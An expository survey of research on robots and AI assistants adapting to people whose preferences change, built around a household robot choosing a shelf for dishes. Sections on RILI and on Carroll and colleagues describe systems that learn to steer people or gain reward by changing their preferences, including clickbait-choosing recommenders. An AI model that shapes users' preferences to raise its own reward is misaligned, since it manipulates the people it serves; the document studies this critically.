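A person who stops correcting the robot may still want the dishes on the low shelf. They may start putting their own dishes on the high shelf to keep everything together, so that their behaviour matches the robot's although their preference hasn't changed. But after several months they may come to like the high shelf, in which case the robot has changed their preference. If the robot went back to the low shelf, only a person who still preferred it would be glad.

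When a person and a robot adjust to each other, researchers call it co-adaptation. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines this as two or more parties changing their behaviour or mental models at the same time while they work together. By this definition, a person who only puts up with the high shelf has also adapted.

In their overview of adaptation models, Nikolaidis and colleagues distinguish a person's policy, which is how they act, from their reward. In most of their models, the robot's actions can change only the policy. In one, the person's reward can also move towards the robot's as they see the results of its actions. Even then, what the person ultimately wants may stay the same. For example, someone who learns from the robot that fewer glasses break on the high shelf may have wanted unbroken glasses all along.

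One test would be for the robot to stop putting dishes away for a few weeks. If the person goes back to the low shelf, they had probably only adjusted to the robot. If they keep using the high shelf, they may prefer it now, or they may be acting out of habit.

### How readily people follow a robot

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, built a robot that estimates how willing a person is to follow it. The person steers a robot arm with a joystick to pick up one of two bottles, but the robot may rate the other bottle as the better choice. The model assumes that a person who sees the robot pursuing a different goal adopts that goal with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. If α is 0.25, the probability that the person has switched after five disagreements is 76 per cent.

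The robot doesn't know α, so it assigns a probability to each of five values from 0 to 1. Suppose each starts at 20 per cent and the person can clearly see what the robot is aiming for. If the person refuses to follow once, the probability that α is 0 rises to 40 per cent, and a second refusal raises it to 53 per cent. The robot receives 11 points for the bottle it considers better and 10 for the other, but loses 0.32 points for each step of disagreement. Over four steps it would lose more than the one point it could gain, so it gives way to people who seem stubborn.

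In an experiment with 51 people, each participant first chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal for the robot. Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot, 12 guided it to that bottle in at least one of three trials, and nine did so in the last trial. Only two of the 17 people whose robot simply followed them changed goals. Trust did not differ significantly between these two groups.

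A robot that inferred preferences from the last trial would have concluded that nine of the 16 people wanted a bottle they had not originally chosen. It could not have detected this mistake from how much they trusted it. However, people probably cared little which bottle went first, and the researchers had told them that the robot might not follow their inputs. People may be less willing to defer to a robot about how their own kitchen is arranged.

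### Learning several patterns of response

A robot could take such adjustments into account if it knew how the person responds to it. Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, describe a method called RILI that learns several models of this response. In each round of a task, the person follows a strategy, such as picking a particular block. Between rounds, the strategy changes according to a rule:

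next strategy = f(current strategy, what happened to the robot in the last round).

Earlier methods assumed that everyone followed the same rule f. RILI allows for several rules, because some people copy the robot, others avoid its choices or ignore it, and the same person may switch rules.

In the cupboard example, how much the robot can learn from where the person puts a dish depends on the person's rule for responding to the robot. If they ignore the robot, a dish on the high shelf multiplies the odds of "high" by 4. If they always copy the robot's last placement, it leaves the odds unchanged. RILI doesn't make this calculation, since it predicts what people will do without separating their preference from their response to the robot.

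Parekh and Losey first tested RILI in a virtual game of tag. Twenty-two people hid around the edge of a circle while the robot tried to predict where they were and reach them. The robot started with no experience of the game and learned over 15,000 rounds, without any signal when a new player took over. It caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI, an earlier method with a single rule.

RILI also affected where people hid. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, where it could reach people more easily. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in that half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. The robot's reward depended only on how close it got to the person, and it learned to steer people because this increased the reward.

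In each round of the second study, a participant and a robot arm each picked one of five coloured blocks, and the robot tried to match the participant's choice. The robot had trained for 10,000 rounds with simulated people before playing 30 rounds with each of the 11 participants. RILI matched more choices than LILI for ten of them.

LILI's results include a small example of the feedback loop. LILI picked the middle block 87 per cent of the time, which Parekh and Losey explain as a safe guess when the robot can't predict the person's choice. Two participants tended to copy the robot's previous choice, so they picked the middle block too. A robot that took their choices as preferences would have concluded that they liked the middle block.

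### Help that arrives before the person has decided

A robot that anticipates what someone wants may influence what they decide. Newman and colleagues write in their BLR-HAC paper that research has shown that a robot's help affects people's final decisions. They cite an experiment from *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020), but the experiment's results support a weaker claim.

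Ninety-nine people chose from three bins of unfamiliar sweets, which they could keep. The robot used an eye tracker to estimate which bin each person liked best. For a third of the people, the robot arm moved towards that bin before they pressed a button to choose. For another third, it moved towards the bin they seemed to like least, and for the rest it stayed still.

When the robot moved towards the predicted favourite, 42 per cent of people chose that bin, compared with 33 per cent when it stayed still. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of moving towards the least-liked bin. With 33 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect, as reliably detecting a nine-point difference would take more than 400 per group. The predictions were also no better than chance when the robot stayed still, so the researchers had no good measure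 of what people would otherwise have chosen.

Some participants wrote that the movement had influenced them. One felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and picked a different bin from the one they had first wanted. Another briefly considered changing their mind after the robot guessed correctly, but kept their choice to make the robot's job easier. If some people follow a robot and others defy it, many individual choices could change without much effect on the average.

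Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues argue in *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) that a physical robot may influence people more than a program on a screen, because its adaptations are harder to overlook and seem more intentional. Some of the studies they review found that people in healthcare settings trusted and engaged with physical robots more than tablets, but others found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart.

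### When a robot gains by changing the person

A robot that plans far ahead may have an incentive to change what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of planning. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of their effects, and one fixed reward. The extended model adds the person's state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of the person has its own reward, and the robot's actions can change the person's state as well as the world.

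Suppose the robot is clumsy with the high shelf, so someone who prefers that shelf values each dish there at only 0.6. Someone who prefers the low shelf values each dish there at 1. Both value a dish on the shelf they don't prefer at −1. The person starts out preferring the high shelf, but comes to prefer the low one after the robot puts ten dishes on it.

If the robot puts 100 dishes on the high shelf, the person's total satisfaction is 60. If it puts them all on the low shelf, the first ten add −10 and the other 90 add 90, for a total of 80. A robot that maximises the sum of the person's satisfaction at each moment will therefore use the low shelf and change their preference, provided it plans more than 50 dishes ahead.

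A designer who assumed that the person's preference was fixed could easily reward the robot for changing it by mistake. The person's standards would change, but the designer would add up their ratings as if the standards had stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this problem. They also study a simple setting with two possible preferences, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. They prove that if the person's average satisfaction after the change is higher than the robot could achieve without it, influencing them is always the best plan over a long enough period.

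Planning only a short way ahead does not fully solve the problem, because some influence brings an immediate reward. A recommender that plans one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the person less satisfied with later recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preference should count. The third column of the table shows each one applied to 100 dishes at this cupboard.

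| Name | Preference that judges each dish | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one the person has at that moment | Uses the low shelf and changes the person | Rewards influence |
| Final | The one they have at the end | Uses the low shelf and changes the person | Rewards influence even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| Initial | The one they had at the start | Uses the high shelf | Can prevent later changes of mind |
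| Natural shifts | The one they would have had without the robot | Uses the high shelf unless they would have changed anyway | Gives no credit for helping them develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, but the robot may not affect how it develops | Uses the high shelf | Often leaves the robot little it may do |
| Myopic | The current one, looking one dish ahead | Uses the high shelf | Limits planning and still allows quick forms of influence |
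| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to decide which preference is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every preference they could have, and none may judge the result worse than inaction | Leaves the dishes on the counter | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight criteria they compared either risk encouraging undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Judging the robot by the person's initial preference can go wrong, even though it seems to give the robot no reason to change that preference. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that served his initial preference would make him a poet and keep him one, even if he became very unhappy.

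Judging silent changes by natural shifts is attractive because the robot would follow changes the person would have made anyway and ignore those it caused. To do this, the robot would have to know how the person's preference would have developed without it, but it can only observe the person while they live with it.

The examples are simple and invented, and the analysis assumes that the robot knows the possible preferences and how its actions affect them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since even complete knowledge would not settle which preference to serve. Most methods for tracking silent changes simply use the current estimate to choose the next action. A robot that works this way has little incentive to change the person deliberately, but it can still do so by accident.

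*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that robots should model their influence on people and use it deliberately, for example by slowing down to regain someone's trust. In its preliminary study, students were told to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who did not know the instructions gave competence ratings, which correlated with the instructions at 0.69. The robot's movements affected what people thought of it, but the study did not test whether they also affected what people wanted.

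The reward Tsoi and colleagues propose also includes the person's satisfaction, which depends partly on expectations that the robot can influence. They suggest that a robot might please people by exceeding low expectations, but it could then benefit from keeping expectations low. They acknowledge that any ability to influence people for the better can also be used for the worse, but argue that ignoring this influence would be riskier than modelling it.

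### The earlier preference or the later one

Suppose someone wanted their dishes on the high shelf when the robot arrived and wants them on the low shelf a year later. One reason to serve the later preference is that the person who holds it is the one who has to use the cupboard now. They may also have learned, for example, that the low shelf is easier on their back. A robot that kept to the earlier preference might wear them down until they gave up the new one.

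The case for following the earlier preference is strongest when the robot caused the change. The person's approval is then weak evidence that the change was good, because they might have approved just as much if the robot had pushed them the other way. People also sometimes want an earlier decision to override their later wishes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food.

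In the cupboard example, the person may have come to prefer the low shelf because the robot wore them down, or because they used it and found it more convenient. The calculation alone can't settle the question, because it is the same in both cases, while many people would object only if the robot had worn the person down.

The order of events can help show whether the robot caused the change. If the person started using the low shelf while the robot was still using the high one, the robot probably didn't lead them to it, and it should follow the new preference. If the robot used the low shelf first and the person followed weeks later, the robot's influence is a more likely explanation. Even then, the robot should usually put the dishes where the person now wants them, but its designer should not count the person's satisfaction as evidence that the robot was right to start using the low shelf.

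## Asking the person, and acting so that the response is informative

A robot that suspects a person's preference has changed can ask. It can learn from an answer what would otherwise take several interactions, and it can distinguish causes that produce the same behavior, such as a new preference and a sore shoulder. But robots usually ask when they are unsure, and after an unannounced change a robot is often confident in a wrong model, so it doesn't ask.

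The robot that Ghose and colleagues built to work without a fixed list of goals uses such a rule. It measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the robot is certain of one goal and highest when all goals are equally likely. It asks a question when the entropy exceeds a penalty for interrupting. That penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from asking too often.

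Suppose the cupboard robot uses this rule with a threshold of 60 per cent of the maximum entropy. If it assumes a fixed preference and has seen ten dishes go on the high shelf, it will ask only after nine in a row have gone on the low one. If it assumes a 0.5 per cent chance of change per dish, it will ask after three, however long the history. But if the robot puts all the dishes away itself and the person doesn't react, it gets no evidence of a change to make it unsure.

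### Written notes, questions and corrections

Liang and colleagues designed a method for this problem, Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF). The agent is a language model that keeps short written notes on each user, such as "Avery's favourite drink is herbal tea", and works in three steps.

The robot first searches its notes for any that are relevant to the request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks a question and writes down the answer. It then acts on the request, the notes and any answer. If the user objects to the result, the robot uses the correction to revise its notes.

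Before storing anything, a language model checks whether the user's reply contains personal information, so a "thank you" leaves the notes unchanged. The agent then finds the most similar existing note and, if the two are similar enough, merges them into one updated note. Otherwise it adds a new one. A further check looks for signs that a preference has changed, such as "used to like" or "now I prefer", and treats a remark like "I like tea when tired" as an addition. This works when people say that their preference has changed, but not when they only show it through an action, such as moving a bowl to the low shelf.

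### Why questions alone are not enough

Liang and colleagues prove that an agent needs corrections to keep up with changing preferences. Suppose it carries out T tasks, the preference switches at most K times, and the agent never considers a task ambiguous. If it ignores corrections, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T. If it updates at the first mistake after each switch, it makes at most about K mistakes, regardless of T.

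The cupboard example illustrates the proof. A robot has 200 dishes to put away, and at some point the person's preference will switch from the high shelf to the low one, with every dish equally likely to be the first after the switch. The robot gets no corrections and asks no questions, so it observes the same things whenever the switch happens and can do no better than choosing a shelf for each dish in advance. For the 150th dish, the high shelf is wrong with probability 3/4 and the low shelf with probability 1/4. The best plan is to change shelves halfway through, which puts 50 dishes on the wrong shelf on average, or 500 if there are 2,000 dishes. A robot that updates after the first correction misplaces one dish in either case.

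The result depends on the agent asking only when a task seems ambiguous. A robot that also asked at regular intervals, even when it had high confidence in its model, would detect the switch without any corrections.

The proof also assumes that a correction reveals the right answer, but the person at the cupboard can make mistakes. If the robot uses whichever shelf the last dish ended up on, and one final placement in five is a slip, it will start in the wrong place for 40 of every 200 dishes, even if the preference never changes. The number of mistakes is again proportional to time. Missing corrections do less damage than mistaken ones, as long as people don't stop correcting the robot altogether. If someone corrects a random half of the robot's mistakes, the average only rises from one mistake per switch to two. Liang and colleagues leave mistaken feedback to future work.

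A second result is that an agent that doesn't ask questions keeps making mistakes on ambiguous tasks. If the person answers truthfully, one well-chosen question with four possible answers cuts the chance of a mistake to a quarter or less, and two such questions cut it to a sixteenth. Questions therefore help when the agent has detected its own uncertainty, and corrections help when it is confident but wrong.

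### The test with simulated users

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF in two settings. In object handling, 40 simulated users asked for items or told the agent to put something away, and each user gave 30 tasks per phase. In shopping, 20 simulated users asked the agent to choose a product, and each gave 45 tasks per phase. The agent could ask at most one question per task.

The agent first learned each user's preferences from feedback, then the researchers tested it without feedback. They changed the preferences without telling the agent, let it learn from feedback again, and ran a second test without feedback. In object handling, they reversed the reasoning behind each preference. For example, one user who had wanted things on high shelves for hygiene now wanted them on low shelves for easy access.

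| Tasks completed correctly in the tests | Object handling, before the change | Object handling, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF, with both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In object handling, the agent that could only ask did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its notes gave a clear answer to each request, so it detected no ambiguity and rarely asked, although it was often wrong. In one example, it kept bringing Avery herbal tea after Avery had started to prefer coffee. The second test was also easier than the first for the agent with no memory, which makes the asking-only agent's decline more striking.

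In shopping, the asking-only agent continued to do much better than the one without a memory. One reason may be that each product had several relevant features and the agent could ask about only one per task. That would have left more gaps in its notes, so it would have kept asking. The researchers also reshuffled the shopping preferences instead of reversing them, so some old notes may still have been right.

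After the change, most of the adaptation came from corrections. Adding questions to corrections raised success by only half a percentage point in object handling, which is within the margin of error, and by 3.4 points in shopping. Questions helped most at the very beginning, when they prevented many wrong guesses about new users.

The simulated users made adaptation easier than it would be in a real kitchen. When the agent brought the wrong drink, Avery, one of these users, said that the old preference had changed and named the new one, so the agent lacked this information only until its first mistake.

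### Actions that test the person

A robot can also learn about a person's preferences by taking an action that people with different preferences would respond to differently. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues developed this idea for self-driving cars in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016). A car that wants to change lanes may not know whether the driver beside it is paying attention. Attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike while the car stays in its lane, but if it edges towards theirs, an attentive driver will react and a distracted one may not.

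The car predicts how each type of driver would respond to each possible manoeuvre and scores the manoeuvre by

entropy before − expected entropy after + λ × progress and safety.

The first two terms reward the car for reducing its uncertainty about the driver, and λ sets the weight of its ordinary goals. The car tested drivers by edging into a lane, braking lightly in front of someone, or creeping forward at a junction, though the researchers hadn't programmed any of these tests.

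Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car judged whether drivers were attentive more accurately when it tested them than when it only watched. It also backed off when the driver seemed distracted, because its objective included safety.

Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the driver's state stayed fixed, but pointed out that a test might change it, for example by making a cautious driver more aggressive. They also didn't ask whether people minded being tested. At the cupboard, deliberately putting a bowl in the wrong place might be informative but would soon irritate the person.

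After a silent change, information gain has the same weakness as questions. If the robot is certain of the old preference, its belief has zero entropy, so it calculates that a test would give it no information.

### Leaving the decisive step to the person

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, identify informative situations by looking for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. For every pair of goals, the robot measures how much the probabilities of the person's next actions differ between the two. It adds up the results, and a situation counts as a critical decision point if the total exceeds a threshold.

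By this definition, the robot's current beliefs don't affect how informative a situation is. Suppose the person is holding a bowl in front of two half-empty shelves. Someone who prefers the high shelf puts the bowl there with probability 0.8, and someone who prefers the low shelf does so with probability 0.2, so the probabilities differ by 0.6. If the low shelf is full, both people use the high one and the difference is 0. If the robot has already put the bowl on the high shelf, someone who prefers that shelf leaves it there with probability 0.8. Someone who prefers the low shelf but has grown tired of correcting the robot might leave it there with probability 0.6, a difference of only 0.2.

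The cupboard robot could therefore carry the dishes to the counter and leave a few for the person to put away. This takes the person a little effort, but the robot doesn't have to make a deliberate mistake, and it works even if the robot's estimate of the answer has little uncertainty.

In cooking experiments by Ghose and colleagues, if the person may be making either a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

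The robot chooses each action by looking ahead four moves, in the same way as the group's method for cooks who switch recipes, which looks ahead three. It scores each possible future by how useful the robot's actions would be for many recipes, so that they help even if its guess is wrong, and by how much the person's actions would reveal. Unlike the general definition, the cooking version depends partly on the robot's beliefs, because a neural network estimates the probability of each recipe.

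The researchers simulated 30 recipes three times each, with an average of 18.7 necessary steps. They then tried two recipes on a real robot arm, with one of the researchers as the cook.

| Method | Extra steps in simulation | Extra steps, real smoothie | Extra steps, real parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the full history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
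| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which works on the likeliest recipe without trying to reveal it | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the new method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of a session and its last wrong guess around the middle. With the information-gain method, the robot often took a specific action too early, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie, because the method favored actions that would quickly make it certain of a recipe, even the wrong one. The new method needed both parts of its score, usefulness and informativeness. With usefulness alone, the robot kept to general actions and avoided the specific ones the recipe needed, and with informativeness alone, it predicted the recipe poorly.

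They also tested the idea in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person has good reason to conceal the goal. The robot showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched where the hider went next. With a researcher controlling the hider, the robot took 27 time steps on average to catch them, compared with 51 for a robot that chased whenever it saw the hider and 66 for one that explored at random. Moving out of sight is the useful part for a household robot, because a person who shelves dishes while the robot is elsewhere is less likely to be reacting to it.

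The method assumes that the person makes no mistakes and never changes goals during a task, and the researchers leave goal changes to future work. To follow an unannounced change, the robot would also need a model that allows for one, such as the hidden Markov model described earlier. Otherwise, it could act in a way that reveals the new preference and then treat the person's response as a mistake.

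### What a question is worth

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general formula for the value of a question:

expected result of acting after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking.

A question can give the robot useful information only if some possible answer would change what the robot does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this principle to a household robot. A language model predicts the answer by simulating a user with preferences the robot estimates are likely, and the robot then recalculates how well it could do with that answer.

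These calculations depend on the robot's belief, which may be out of date after a silent change. A robot that is certain of "high" predicts that the person will answer "high", so it concludes that asking would be a waste of time. To avoid this, the robot has to start from a realistic estimate of how often people change their minds, which its notes on the person's current preferences don't provide.

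Suppose the robot is working with the person who switches shelves once in 200 dishes, and it uses the cumulative sum test, which raises an alarm when enough contrary dishes have built up. After an alarm, the robot asks whether the preference has changed before it switches shelves. If the person answers correctly, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary question instead of several misplaced dishes.

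| Alarm threshold | Misplaced dishes per 200 without asking | Misplaced dishes per 200 if the robot asks first | Questions per 200 dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 11 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.1 | 1.4 |

If a question bothers the person as much as one misplaced dish, the robot should use a threshold of 3. The total annoyance is then 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, compared with about 8 for the best robot that never asks. If a question bothers them only a quarter as much, the robot should use a threshold of 2, for a total of 4.7. If it bothers them twice as much, the robot shouldn't ask at all. Asking stops being worthwhile when a question bothers the person about as much as one and a half misplaced dishes.

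The gain is modest because this person's behaviour is already informative. Questions help far more when the robot puts everything away and the person never reacts, because the alarm then never goes off. Without questions, the robot would be wrong on about half the dishes in the long run.

In that case, the robot has to ask at intervals. If it asks every n dishes, it uses the wrong shelf for about n/2 dishes after each switch and asks 200/n questions between switches. If each question costs as much as c misplaced dishes, the total is

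n/2 + 200c/n,

which is smallest when n = √(400c). With c = 1, the robot should ask every 20 dishes, and it will misplace ten dishes and ask ten questions for every real change. With c = 4, it should ask every 40. For someone who switches only once in 2,000 dishes, the best interval with c = 1 is about 63.

A robot that keeps a belief about the preference and allows for change can arrive at such a schedule without a separate rule. If the chance of change is 0.5 per cent per dish, a robot that starts out certain of "high" is only 91 per cent sure after 20 dishes without any evidence. The entropy of its belief keeps rising until a question is worth asking. A robot that stores "prefers the high shelf" as a plain note does not become less certain over time.

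Questions may also be more of a burden during a task than afterwards. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots that ask people about their belongings, found only tentative evidence of this, but one participant described having moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about an earlier one. At the cupboard, a good moment to ask might be when the last dish of a load has been put away, before the person starts something else.

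A robot can also reveal what it believes without asking a question. *Vision* (2026) suggests that an assistant should explain its choices by citing what it has observed, such as the user having accepted the same suggestion on the last three workdays, instead of giving a percentage. This makes wrong assumptions easier to spot. A cupboard robot could mention that it is using the high shelf because the person did so last month. The person only needs to respond if the robot is wrong, and the robot can make the remark even when it is sure.

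*Vision* also recommends fitting the question to what the robot doesn't know. If it has been relying on what most people like, it should ask about the person's general preference. If it knows the general preference but not the situation, it should ask about the situation. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the robot may do better to wait.

### When people want an assistant to check

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured when people want an assistant to check. For each of 500 conversations in five languages, three annotators chose the best reply. In some conversations, the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it. In others, the evidence had become unclear, or newer evidence had replaced the old preference.

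| Reply people chose | Preference established | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Change course to fit the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Few people wanted the assistant to carry on as before once there was some sign of change. Even when the evidence pointed to a new preference, only about a quarter wanted it simply to switch, while 45 per cent preferred a question or a check. This supports having the robot ask when the alarm is raised, before it changes shelves.

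The results in the first column are less encouraging for scheduled questions. People almost never chose a question when the preference looked established, and after a silent change it still looks established to the assistant because nothing has contradicted it. But the annotators judged single replies and didn't live with an assistant that had been wrong for months, so the study can't show whether they would accept an occasional check to prevent that.

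Current assistants tend to act on a preference when they should check it first. Dey and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, which have since been replaced by newer models. When the models wrote their own replies, they mainly acted on the known preference in 83 per cent of cases where it was established. But they also did so in 59 per cent of cases where it was uncertain and 52 per cent where it had been revised.

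When the models chose from four candidate replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82 per cent of the time for uncertain preferences and 84 per cent for revised ones. When they wrote their own replies, they used a suitable approach only 37 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively. When the researchers told them which approach to take, they followed it in 95 per cent of cases. The main difficulty was therefore deciding to check.

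Prompting didn't solve this. Giving the models examples of suitable replies raised their score by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones, because the models became more cautious in both cases. Dey and colleagues got better results by training four smaller models, rewarding them when their internal signals of which approach they were about to take matched what people had chosen in the same situation. The share of suitable replies rose to 65.5 per cent, from 55.5 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning. About a third of replies were still unsuitable, and all the conversations contained some verbal evidence about the preference, which a robot watching someone put away dishes may not get.
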